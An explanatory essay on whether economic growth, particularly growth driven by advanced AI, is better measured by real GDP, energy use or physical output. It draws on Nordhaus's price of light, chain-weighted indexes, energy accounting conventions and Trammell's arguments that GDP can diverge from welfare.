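# Measuring economic growth by energy use or physical output instead of GDP

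## What GDP, energy use and physical output each measure

Economic growth is an increase in what an economy produces. Governments and economists usually measure it with real GDP, the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Some researchers who study very large technological change would instead track the energy a society uses or its physical output, counted in tonnes, kilowatt-hours or machines, because GDP depends on prices and the changes they study would radically alter prices.

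Forecasts about artificial intelligence have prompted debate over which measure to use. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Forecasters have added a numerical threshold to that definition, usually in terms of GDP. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo reports that Ajeya Cotra defines it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. He also reports that Paul Christiano calls the arrival of powerful AI "slow" if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the sum of all countries' GDP. An economy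 growing at 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with 23 years at 3%, which is closer to the growth the world has been used to.

Oddly, both events that anchor the definition happened before any government compiled GDP, and the earlier one happened before anyone used money.

### Who proposes physical measures, and for what

Measuring growth by energy use predates the interest in AI. In the 1940s the American anthropologist Leslie White proposed ranking cultures by the energy they harness per person per year and the efficiency of the tools that use it. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked whole civilisations by their energy use. A "Type II" civilisation on his scale uses the full output of its star, and Kardashev calculated that humanity would reach that level in 3,200 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. According to *AI Hastens Limits to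 Exponential Growth* (2026), world energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. At that rate, the same calculation gives roughly 1,500 years.

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, calls it "the only universal currency", since people must convert some form of it to get anything done. The historian Ian Morris builds on energy capture, his measure of all the energy a society takes from its surroundings per person per day in food, fuel and raw materials. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, quotes both men and charts Morris's energy series beside GDP per head, life expectancy, extreme poverty, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. Muehlhauser includes energy because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of it, but uses it to supplement GDP rather than replace it.

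Recent writers on AI are interested in these measures for other reasons. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to study how fast factories, machines and power plants could build more of themselves once labour no longer limits them. Binder's discussion of that work with the research group Forethought also covered why physical output matters for hard power, meaning military and coercive strength. The economist Philip Trammell, who argues more broadly that GDP can stop tracking prosperity altogether, recommends energy consumption only as an index of how quickly humanity uses up the resources within its reach in the cosmos (*GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, 2026).

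People who favour physical measures want to know different things. Morris needs a measure that works for societies that left no record of prices. Binder is looking for a limit on the rate of production, and Trammell's index is about depletion. A measure could serve any one of these purposes well and still be a poor guide to whether people live better.

### How real GDP combines quantities

GDP adds up the money value of final goods. It counts the loaf a family buys but not the flour the baker bought, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Nominal GDP, the raw total, rises when either quantities or prices rise. Real GDP is meant to isolate the change in quantities, as Whelan explains in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000), a Federal Reserve paper on the American accounts.

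Separating price from quantity is easy for a single good. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, gives an example in *Estimating Methods* in which buyers spend $14 on a good whose price index is 112, so real output of that good is $12.50 in reference-year prices. Where BEA has a physical count, it can also multiply the count by a reference-year price. Real GDP is therefore already a measure of quantities, with prices used as weights to determine how much a tonne of bread counts relative to a computer.

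The hard part is choosing which year's prices. Until 1996 BEA picked a base year and valued every other year's output at that year's prices. Since then it has used chain-weighting: it computes growth year by year, weighting each good's growth by its current share of spending, and multiplies the yearly results together. For each pair of neighbouring years BEA works out growth twice, once at the earlier year's prices (a Laspeyres index) and once at the later year's (a Paasche index). It then takes the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which economists call the Fisher index:

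growth factor = √[ (Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀) ]

Here p and q stand for the price and quantity of each good, 0 and 1 for the earlier and later year, and Σ for a sum over all goods. Over short periods, the result is close to the average growth in the quantities of goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity grows by 1%, it adds 0.2% to the total.

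### The physical candidates

Energy statistics measure energy at several stages. Primary energy is energy as taken from nature, before losses in conversion to electricity, heat or motion, so coal counts at the full heat it gives when burned. Final energy is what reaches the customer. Useful work is what remains after conversion losses to do the intended job, such as turning a shaft or heating a room. Two-thirds of the world's energy supply goes to waste as heat, according to the think tank Ember in its foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

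Useful work is the closest measure of what people want from energy. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable petrol car, so a country that switches to electric cars can drive just as far while its energy use falls. Only a measure of useful work would stay level. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, would like to publish final and useful energy for every country but report that no open international datasets exist. Most arguments about energy and growth rely on primary energy for the same reason.

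Each of these measures can be a total or a figure per person. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). For some 8.2 billion people, that is about 48,000 kilocalories per person per day, around twenty times what a person eats. The total suits questions about the scale of a civilisation or the strength of a state, while the figure per person suits questions about what an individual can command. If a population doubles and everyone lives as before, only the total doubles. Morris's measure, energy capture, is always per person. It also includes food and raw materials, which modern energy statistics leave out, so his numbers need adjusting before they can be combined with the Energy Institute's.

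Physical output is production measured in physical units such as tonnes, kilowatt-hours or numbers of machines. An analyst can add up the weight of many goods to get tonnage, or track one good that seems important, such as steel, electricity or cars. GDP avoids double counting by including only final goods and services, but tonnage has no such built-in rule, so adding the steel industry's tonnes to the car industry's counts the steel in cars twice.

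Counting a single good avoids that problem, but the good itself can change. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) describes work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who measure American AI computing capacity in "H100 equivalents", multiples of what one Nvidia H100 chip can do. Measured this way, capacity grew by more than 200% a year, faster than spending on it. Counting chips alone would have missed the improvement in each chip. Counting H100 equivalents includes it, but requires deciding that calculating power is the property of a chip worth counting.

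### Bread and computers

In this example, whose figures are all invented, an economy makes only bread and computers. At the start it bakes 1,000 tonnes of bread, which sells for $1,000 a tonne, and builds 20 computers, which sell for $5,000 each. Ten years later it bakes 1,100 tonnes at the same price and builds 200 computers at $500 each. Bread output has grown by 10% and computer output by 900%. A computer weighs 10 kilograms and takes 2 gigajoules of energy to make, while a tonne of bread takes 10 gigajoules. (A gigajoule is about 278 kilowatt-hours.)

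| Measure | Start | Ten years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at old prices | $1,100,000 | $2,100,000 | 91% |
| Value at new prices | $1,010,000 | $1,200,000 | 19% |
| Weight | 1,000.2 tonnes | 1,102 tonnes | 10% |
| Energy used in production | 10,040 gigajoules | 11,400 gigajoules | 14% |

At old prices the 180 extra computers are worth $900,000, nearly as much as all the bread at the start. At new prices they are worth $90,000. A Fisher index that compares only the first and last years shows growth of 51%, which is between the growth rates at old and new prices. If the change happened at a steady pace and statisticians chained the index year by year, as BEA does, they would get about 33%, because computers are never more than a tenth of spending in any year.

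Real accounts behave the same way. Whelan recalculated American growth for 1998 using the prices of different base years and got 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. A main cause was the collapse in the price of computers of a given quality. Goods whose prices fall fastest also tend to be those whose quantities grow fastest, and an old base year gives them a heavy weight. This is why BEA gave up fixed base years, and why returning to them would not answer GDP's critics. Trammell gives the example of an ocean that turns into orange juice. The only result would be free juice for people near a beach, but growth measured at last year's juice price would be enormous.

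The energy row of the table rests on an unstated assumption that each good takes as much energy to make at the end as at the start. If the bakers improve their ovens and use 8.5 gigajoules per tonne instead of 10, total energy use at the end is 9,750 gigajoules, 3% less than at the start, even though the economy makes more of both goods. Because energy is an input to production, a fall in its use can reflect either greater efficiency or lower output. The measures have also diverged widely in practice. According to the Energy Institute's figures, world energy demand rose six-fold over the past 75 years, while the world economy grew 14-fold. These increases work out at about 2.4% and 3.6% a year.

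### What physical units offer, and the trouble with adding them

The most obvious advantage of physical units is that they don't require prices. A joule is the same quantity in a market economy, a planned economy and a village without money. An economist estimating the GDP of an early farming settlement has to assign prices to barley that nobody sold and huts that nobody rented. An archaeologist estimating its energy use needs evidence of diets, hearths, animals and building materials. The result may be rough, but it measures energy that people actually used. This makes it possible to compare economies across thousands of years.

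Growth in a physical total also depends only on the totals at the two dates being compared. For example, steel output in 1925 and 2025 is enough to calculate how much it grew between those years. A chained index needs data for every year in between and can suffer from path dependence, meaning that its final value may depend on the route taken as well as on the start and end points. Trammell shows that two economies can have the same starting goods and the same final goods but different real GDP. In the bread and computer economy, changing the number of links in the chain moved measured growth from 51% to 33%, while the weight of output grew by 10% in both cases.

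The 10% figure, however, barely reflects the tenfold rise in computers, perhaps the only historically notable change of the decade. If the economy had built no extra computers, its tonnage would have grown by 10.0% instead of 10.2%. Similarly, the combined tonnage of gravel and microchips is almost entirely gravel. This is the aggregation problem. It arises for every measure that tries to cover a whole economy, because goods differ in kind and some rule has to set how much of one equals how much of another.

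One way to add up different goods is by weight, which favours heavy ones. Weight can mislead even for a single good. One exajoule takes about 40 million tonnes of hard coal or 95 million tonnes of lignite and similar low-grade coal, so a country that switched from hard coal to low-grade coal could dig twice as much and get less heat. Energy is a better common unit than weight because physics determines how many joules are in a tonne of coal or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. However, a joule of heat in lukewarm water can do much less than a joule of electricity, which can run a motor or a data centre. An analyst who wants to weight goods by what they are worth to people will end up using prices, which makes the measure a version of real GDP.

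Binder's work on the physical reproduction of capital shows how hard it is to avoid using prices. It states the size of each industry in current dollars, and Binder warns readers not to take the resulting industry shares too literally because relative prices would shift as the economy changed.

If every good grows by the same percentage, the weights make no difference. Old prices, new prices and tonnes all give the same growth rate, and so do joules if techniques do not change. The measures diverge when the composition of the economy changes. The choice of measure therefore matters most during technological revolutions, which change that composition and are the cases of greatest interest to forecasters.

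### How statisticians count nuclear, solar and wind power

Primary energy has a single unit and long official records, but measuring it still depends on a convention. A coal plant uses about three units of heat from fuel to deliver one unit of electricity, and statisticians count all three as primary energy. A solar panel burns no fuel, so statisticians have to choose how much primary energy to count for each kilowatt-hour it generates.

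The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) describes three ways to count the energy in noncombustible renewables in *Alternative Measures for the Energy Content of Noncombustible Renewables* (2024). The fossil fuel equivalency approach, also called the substitution method, counts the fuel a fossil plant would have burned to make the same electricity. The captured energy approach, or physical energy content method, counts only the electricity produced. The incident energy approach counts all the sunlight that strikes the panel, or all the wind that passes through the rotor. Because a nuclear reactor makes heat first, statisticians using the physical energy content method divide its electricity by the efficiency of a nuclear plant, about 33%. Ritchie and Rosado calculate how this affects the figure for 100 terawatt-hours of electricity.

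| Source of 100 terawatt-hours | Primary energy, substitution method | Primary energy, physical energy content |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 300 | 300 |
| Nuclear | 250 | about 300 |
| Solar | 250 | 100 |

If a country replaces coal plants that generate 100 terawatt-hours a year with solar panels that generate the same amount, its primary energy use for that electricity falls by a sixth under the substitution method and by two-thirds under the physical energy content method. Under the incident energy approach, it rises by two-thirds or more, because EIA puts the efficiency of solar panels below 20%, so 100 terawatt-hours of output implies over 500 of sunlight. Growth measured by primary energy could therefore rise or fall depending on the accounting method, even though the country generates the same amount of electricity.

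The effect on national totals is smaller but already visible. The Congressional Research Service's *How Is Primary Energy Defined and Used?* (2024) compares the conventions for the United States in 2022. Renewable sources other than biomass supplied 9% of primary energy by fossil fuel equivalency and 4% by physical energy content, and the national total was about 5% lower under the second convention. At its 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, world energy supply would take about three years to grow by 5%.

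EIA switched from fossil fuel equivalency to captured energy in September 2023, partly to match international standards and partly because comparing renewables with fossil fuel makes less sense as renewables grow and begin to displace one another. The Energy Institute has also dropped the substitution method. Both organizations revised their whole historical series, so the switch caused no artificial jump. But the two conventions still give different growth rates for a country's energy use, and the gap widens as the country gets more of its electricity from sun and wind. Better instruments couldn't close this gap, because it comes from the choice of convention.

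### Four questions for any measure

A measure of very large economic change has to be judged on episodes whose importance is already clear, or clear enough to argue about. GDP should be tested as strictly as energy use and physical output.

Did the measure register the change? A tenfold rise in computers that adds 0.2 points to tonnage has, for practical purposes, gone unrecorded.

Forecasters want early warning of a change in growth, so a series whose trend changes a century after the decisive inventions is useful mainly to historians.

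A measure of growth that often rises when nothing important has happened is no better than one that doesn't change when something has. Energy use climbs in a cold winter, for example, and American output appears to have grown by 37.4% in 1998 if it is valued at 1970 prices.

Useful work, real GDP and primary energy each present measurement problems. Useful work may be the most sensible energy concept, but most countries have no publicly available figures for it. Real GDP depends on price indexes that must account for changes in quality, and primary energy depends on a convention for counting sunlight.

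## What real GDP misses: cheaper light and new goods

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an error in the index causes an error in measured growth, which compounds for as long as it lasts. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how large such an error can become by comparing a traditional index of lighting prices with his own index of the price of light itself, which goes back to Babylonian times.

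### The price of a lumen-hour

Lighting suits this test because an instrument can measure what people want from it. A lumen is a unit of visible light, and a lumen-hour is one lumen shining for an hour. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* puts a candle at about 13 lumens and describes Nordhaus's experiments with wood fires, oil lamps and a light meter. Once he knew how much light each device gave and what it cost to run, he could work out the price of a lumen-hour in any period. According to the American research institute AIER, he also expressed that price in hours of work. This allows a comparison with people who gathered their own firewood and had no money.

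A traditional index follows the prices of the things people buy to make light, such as candles, lamp oil and bulbs. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports that those prices rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, while the price of a lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold. Nordhaus concluded that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Combined with the three- to fivefold rise, this implies that the true price fell roughly 300-fold.

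The error arises when people switch from one device to another. The BBC compares it to the price of crossing an ocean. When most travellers move from ships to aircraft, a statistician could replace the sea fare with the air fare. But if the air fare is twice as high and people pay it willingly because flying is faster, it makes little sense to record that the price has doubled. The usual alternative is to follow sea fares until the switch and air fares after it, and to record no price change at the switch itself. Applied to lighting, that method leaves out the gains people made when they replaced candles with gas and gas with electricity, which were most of the total gain.

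Nordhaus's correction greatly increases the measured growth of light but has only a small effect on GDP growth. Traditional indexes understated the growth of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 over 192 years, or between 3.5% and 4% a year. The effect on total growth is this annual rate multiplied by light's share of spending. A typical middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on light in 1800 and under 1% in the 1990s, according to econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018). The correction therefore adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to measured growth at the beginning of the period and less than 0.04 at the end.

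Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) makes a similar calculation over a longer period. It uses an estimate by the researcher Tsao that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of GDP on light for 300 years, and a 162,000-fold fall in the price of light over 6,000 years. It reports a 90% gain in income compared with Babylonian lighting, but these inputs give about 9%.

Nordhaus meant light as an example of a general problem with measuring living standards. If price indexes make the same error for transport, medicine and communication, the small corrections for each add up to a large one. Light is unusual, though, because people want a single property from it, and instruments can measure that property. No instrument measures the equivalent of lumens for a surgical operation or a telephone call, so economists cannot simply repeat the exercise for the rest of the economy.

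### Counting the energy and counting the light

Measuring the energy people use for lighting, instead of relying on price indexes, would also miss most of the improvement, because lamps became so much more efficient. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives Nordhaus's figures for each device's lumens per watt. The last row is a rough figure for a household LED bulb, which needs about 9 watts to match the 860 lumens of an old 60-watt bulb.

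| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.002 |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |
| LED bulb, 2020s | about 95 |

An LED produces nearly a thousand times as much light per watt as a spermaceti candle. George Washington calculated that burning one of these candles for five hours a night cost him £8 a year, more than $1,000 in today's money by econlife's conversion. The candle gave off 13 lumens, which amounted to about 24,000 lumen-hours a year. A 60-watt filament bulb produces that much light in 28 hours, using less than two kilowatt-hours of electricity.

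Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, found that GDP per head in the United Kingdom rose to 15 times its 1800 level by 2000. Over the same period, the use of light per head rose to 6,500 times its initial level, and the cost of light fell to less than one three-thousandth of what it had been.

Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which draws on the same research, puts average lighting efficiency at 30 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700 and 25,000 in 2000. Candles supplied most light in 1800, and their efficiency rose from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour between 1700 and 1900, so the average in 1800 was probably between 30 and 80. If so, the energy each person used for lighting rose 8- to 21-fold from 1800 to 2000, while the light each person used rose 6,500-fold.

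Energy use did at least rise. Tsao's constant spending share implies that people used proportionately more light as it got cheaper, so efficiency gains did not reduce the fuel they burned. If people had wanted only a little more light than they had in 1800, energy use would have fallen even as their homes became brighter.

A direct count of lumen-hours has neither problem, and it also shows the change at the right time. In a radio interview on WFDD, Nordhaus described very modest improvement from Babylonian times until around 1800 and then "an enormous change in the pace". But the count treats every lumen-hour as equally valuable. The first lamp in a house lets someone read after sunset, while later increases include light for empty corridors and car parks that stay lit all night. British people in 2000 had 6,500 times as much light as in 1800, but few would say that lighting did 6,500 times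 as much for them. The count also covers only one good. To combine light with bread and medicine, an analyst has to solve the aggregation problem again, usually by using prices.

### When real GDP tracks welfare

Trammell argues that even if statisticians measured the price of every good as carefully as Nordhaus measured the price of light, real GDP could still fail to track how well people live because of the way it combines goods.

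In symbols, the spending-weighted average that gives real GDP growth, g, is:

g = Σσᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is that good's share of spending. (Trammell sets out the argument for consumption and treats real GDP as what consumption would be if nobody saved.)

This average tracks welfare if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. Preferences are homothetic if people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they become.

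In that case an economist can describe everyone's preferences with a single function, U, that doubles whenever all quantities double. Shoppers keep buying each good until its price is in proportion to its marginal utility, Uᵢ, the extra satisfaction they get from one more unit. If xᵢ is the quantity of good i, its share of spending works out at Uᵢxᵢ ÷ U. Putting that share into the formula gives

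g = Σ(Uᵢxᵢgᵢ) ÷ U = the growth rate of U

Real GDP then grows at the same rate as U. More real GDP always means that people are better off, and the path the economy took makes no difference because U depends only on current quantities.

Nobody has such preferences. Elon Musk, as Trammell notes, spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. In an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell illustrates the consequences with an economy whose only good is horses, which its people ride, milk and skin. Ten horses are better than five, but the benefit of more horses levels off below the standard of living of a middle-class American. An index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles will still, with enough horses, put the horse economy above the American one.

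Trammell and Jones write in *When GDP Misleads* (2026) that economists have understood the problem since the 1970s but commonly ignore it. The problem also affects shorter periods. Baqaee and Burstein used the Covid-19 crisis to show that real consumption and real GDP are unreliable measures of both welfare and production.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example begins with an economy that produces only food. Food output and real GDP both grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once there are more than a handful of performances, their number grows by 1% a year, while food output continues to grow by 5%.

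People get satisfaction from each good separately, and there is a limit to how much they can get from either. Trammell writes the utility from consuming a quantity c of good i as

uᵢ(c) = ūᵢ + (c + c̄ᵢ)^(1−θ) ÷ (1−θ), with θ greater than 1

Because 1−θ is negative, the second term is negative and approaches zero as c increases, so utility rises towards an upper limit, ūᵢ. The constant c̄ᵢ makes utility zero when someone consumes nothing, and a higher θ means people tire of each good sooner.

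Food becomes abundant faster than quartet performances, so the value of an extra meal falls faster than the value of an extra performance. Food gets cheaper relative to quartets, and spending shifts towards quartets. If σ is the share of spending on quartets, real GDP grows by 5% × (1−σ) + 1% × σ. The table shows this growth rate for θ = 2, starting in the year when spending is split equally between the two goods and assuming that people already have plenty of both.

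| Years from equal shares | Share of spending on quartets | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 18 | 67% | 2.3% |
| 36 | 80% | 1.8% |
| 54 | 89% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% |

Over the century covered by the table, measured real GDP grows about fivefold in the economy with the quartet and 131-fold in one where nobody invented it. People in both economies eat exactly the same amount, but only those in the slower-growing one have music. They are better off in every year, even though their real GDP falls further and further behind.

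If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls further. The economy then has a great deal of food and nothing else, just as it would if the quartets had never existed, but its measured real GDP is far lower. Real GDP is path-dependent, and the two paths here differ only by a period of concerts that people enjoyed.

Tonnage does a little better in this case. The weight of food grows by 5% a year in both economies, so an analyst who counted tonnes would conclude that they grew equally fast. An analyst who measured energy would conclude roughly the same, since four musicians in a room use very little. Both analysts would avoid ranking the economies in the wrong order but would leave out the music.

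Trammell and Jones present the example as a case of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards activities whose productivity grows slowly. People usually apply the term to work that resists automation, such as playing in a quartet. Trammell's point is broader, because even a new good made by machines can slow real GDP growth if its output grows more slowly than the average for older goods and it takes a large share of spending.

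### Goods that become free

In a second model, Trammell lets the output of every good explode and finds that real GDP growth stays constant. The model has an endless sequence of goods. Good number n gets cheaper until time n, when it becomes free and people can have as much of it as they like. Before then, a person can make 1 ÷ (n−t) of it with a given effort, where t is the current time, so the amount doubles every time the remaining wait halves.

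A quantity x of any good gives utility 1−e^(−x), which cannot exceed 1. People take all they want of the free goods and spend their budget on goods that are not yet free. With the budget Trammell chooses, they buy only goods that will become free within the next period, and they buy a quantity −log(i) of a good that will become free in i periods. The table shows how three of these goods contribute to growth.

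| Wait until free (periods) | Quantity bought | Weight in spending (average good = 1) | Growth in quantity per period | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |

The last column is the same for every good people buy, so real GDP grows by 400% per period forever. A period can be any length, and if it lasts 200 years, real GDP grows at 2% a year. The number of free goods also rises without limit, and each adds a full unit of utility to everyone's life. The average excludes free goods because nobody spends money on them.

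Trammell compares this to books. Anyone with an internet connection can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, so the supply of copies is now in effect infinite. This increase did not affect GDP growth, because readers had moved their spending to new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since their populations stopped growing quickly. He cites evidence that the main categories of goods first rise and then fall as a share of spending.

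In the model, a general acceleration would still show up in real GDP. If every good became free ten times as soon, each period would last a tenth as long, and real GDP would grow ten times as fast. But a particular good can become enormously more abundant while GDP grows steadily.

Measuring physical output would give almost the opposite impression. An analyst who counted copies of old books would find infinite growth even though everyone already had all the copies they wanted, and would have to decide how much the latest billion copies mattered.

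### Ranking countries, decades and futures

If real GDP can be so badly wrong, its strong correlation with health, education and other signs of a good life needs explaining. Trammell accepts that the correlation holds between countries at one time, between good and bad years in one country, and between one century and the next. But he objects to using GDP to compare possible futures.

He explains the difference with a longer list of goods, in which every invention makes people better off but slows long-run growth. Food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by half that rate, haircuts by a third of it, and so on. In the long run, an economy that has invented the first n goods grows by (5 ÷ n)% a year, which is 5% with one good, 2.5% with two and 1% with five.

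Real GDP still works well in the three familiar comparisons. In any given year, a country with a higher GDP can afford more of every good that exists. If a recession cuts the output of everything by 10%, GDP and welfare both fall. Over several centuries, GDP and welfare both rise because old goods become more plentiful and new ones appear. But when a forecaster compares a future with two goods to a future with five, the one with faster GDP growth is the worse one. Trammell imagines a phone call from 2046 telling us which of two possible futures came about, and argues that we should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

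The example depends on the output of later inventions growing more slowly than that of earlier ones, and Trammell expects readers to doubt this. Semiconductors, for example, are a recent invention, and their output has grown much faster than the supply of musical performances. He offers two reasons why variety might still slow growth. If the number of researchers is fixed, every new good spreads them more thinly. And if producers learn by making things, a new and expensive good made in small numbers will improve more slowly than one already mass-produced.

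Both mechanisms are plausible, but Trammell does not estimate the size of either. He thinks GDP and prosperity are only weakly correlated across possible futures over horizons of 20 years or more, and he declines to assign probabilities to those futures because he doubts that people could agree on them. His examples show that a better future can have slower GDP growth, but not how often that would happen. He also treats explosive GDP growth as a natural central case for a fully automated economy.

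Forecasters who switched from GDP to energy use would face the same difficulty. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes Trammell and Jones's example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, who died in 1836 of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Any forecast of coal consumption would have been almost the same with or without antibiotics. Counting doses would not have helped a forecaster in 1836 either, because nobody knew antibiotics would exist, and growth from zero has no percentage rate.

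### Prices from a fixed year

An obvious fix is to stop updating the weights and value everything at the prices of one early year. Goods that later became cheap would then still count at their earlier, higher prices. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for looking at growth this way in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021).

American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, which Wentworth thinks is far too low. He lists the things on his desk, including a laptop, noise-cancelling earbuds, a phone with detailed maps and an internet connection. He expects that an equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. If so, real GDP measured at 1960 prices should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

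Wentworth attributes the low official figure to the use of recent prices. Transistors are now so cheap that, at today's prices, all the transistors of 1960 and the growth in their number were worth almost nothing. He concludes that real GDP "mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized". He therefore learns very little from its smooth curve about whether AI will arrive gradually or suddenly. Even after a huge jump in technology, some goods, such as paintings by old masters, would remain expensive, and these would dominate the figures.

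Wentworth's explanation fits a series that values every year's output at recent prices, but the American series he charts is chain-weighted, as he acknowledges in a disclaimer. In a chained index, the growth that a good added while people were spending heavily on it remains even if its price later falls. This is why chaining gave more growth than new prices alone in the bread and computer economy. Wentworth thinks his conclusion about long-run growth still holds with chain-weighting. It does in a weaker form, in which a revolutionised good adds to real GDP only while people spend a lot on it.

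Some readers doubted that this is a flaw. One commenter on the essay pointed out that real GDP is designed to measure small changes. Over a short period, prices show how much people value a little more of each good, so the weighted average is a sensible estimate of how much better off they are. If people always spend the same fraction of their income on each good, the chained index remains a perfect measure of welfare even when a price falls by a factor of a trillion. The commenter thinks it is right that a good loses weight in the index when people no longer care much about having more of it.

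The same commenter uses wine made in 2058 to show a problem with using early prices. Nobody can buy it before 2058 at any price, and from then on it will cost about as much as other wine. Measured at an earlier year's prices, its arrival would count as infinite growth, though hardly anyone would notice a difference. Smartphones raise the same problem in practice, since they had no price in 1960. Whelan makes a related objection to fixed weights. The computers Americans bought in 1998 would have been worth an enormous amount at 1992 prices, but Americans would never have bought so many at those prices.

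Wentworth later added that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better than the official figure as a measure of welfare. He recommends it instead as a guide to "how crazy" the present would look to someone from 1960, and GDP at today's prices as a guide to how strange the future would look to us. Trammell rejects that as well. In a reply, he imagines that next year someone finds a cheap way to make caviar and someone else builds a car that runs on it. Drivers would burn vast quantities of caviar, each tonne valued at this year's luxury price. GDP at this year's prices might rise enormously, even though the world would look much as it does now apart from the fuel in its cars. His ocean of orange juice is a more extreme example.

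Fixed early prices therefore have the opposite problem to chain-weighting, because they register every technological revolution, including those that change very little. A physical count of caviar or juice would have the same problem, since using a fixed price just multiplies the count by a constant.

### Free software and other gaps that surveys can fill

Critics of GDP often complain that it leaves out free things. Brynjolfsson (2025) gives two digital examples that benefit consumers. Free online maps leave GDP unchanged, and Wikipedia can lower it because its users stop buying encyclopedias.

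Trammell regards such gaps as measurement problems that economists can in principle solve. When a new good appears, its first buyers usually pay less than the most they would have paid. The difference, called consumer surplus, is part of the invention's benefit, but GDP omits it. The omission is greatest when the good is free from the start. If statisticians knew how much everyone would have paid, they could add the missing amount.

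Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B* (the B stands for benefits), set out a method for measuring what a good is worth to people. They run experiments to find out how much money people require to give up the good for a time, designed so that participants do best by answering truthfully. A 2023 version of the paper estimated that counting Facebook adds between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 points. The smartphone figure is large compared with GDP growth in a rich country, which is often around 2% a year.

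Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the idea to generative AI, as *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) reports. The Americans they surveyed wanted an average of $98 to give up these tools for a month. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or 0.33% of American GDP in 2024.

Measuring energy use or weight could not substitute for these surveys. A smartphone that replaces a camera, a map and a music player reduces the weight of the goods a person owns, and the electricity it uses does not measure how much its owner would miss it.

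A new good's effect on GDP can depend as much on its initial price as on the good itself. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, maximkazhenkov imagines a pill that gives people 30 more years of healthy life. If the pill is very expensive at first and slowly becomes cheaper, it adds a lot to GDP, because people spend heavily on it while its output is growing. If its makers sell it for almost nothing from the start, it adds very little, and by emptying hospitals it could even make the economy appear to shrink. A GDP-B-style survey would show an enormous benefit in both cases.

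Trammell puts several other familiar complaints in the same class. GDP includes the work of cooking a restaurant meal but not a family dinner, though economists can estimate the value of work at home. They can also estimate what people would pay for better weather or more leisure.

None of these additions would change the result in the economy with food and string quartets. Statisticians there already record every price and quantity correctly. When quartets first appear, they are so few that people spend almost nothing on them, so a survey would find no hidden benefit at that point. Growth still falls from 5% towards 1%, because the formula works properly only if tastes stay the same as people get richer, and here they change.

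### What Trammell would track instead

Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP for every purpose, and he suggests a different measure for each of three questions. For the depletion of cosmic resources, he suggests energy use. Energy use doesn't capture improvements in lamps, but that is an advantage for this question, because a kilowatt-hour is gone once used, whether it produced 30 lumen-hours or 25,000.

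He points to an improved version of his work with Jones on the value of a statistical life as a way to measure how well off people are. Economists infer this value from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If workers want $1,000 more a year to accept one additional death per 10,000 workers, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. People who enjoy their lives more, for whatever reason, should demand more money to risk them, so the figure should reflect antibiotics, free software and political freedom without anyone having to list them.

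Part of any increase, however, comes from the fact that an extra dollar means less to a richer person. Trammell and Jones correct for this with the interest rate, since people's willingness to save reveals how fast the value of an extra dollar is changing:

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

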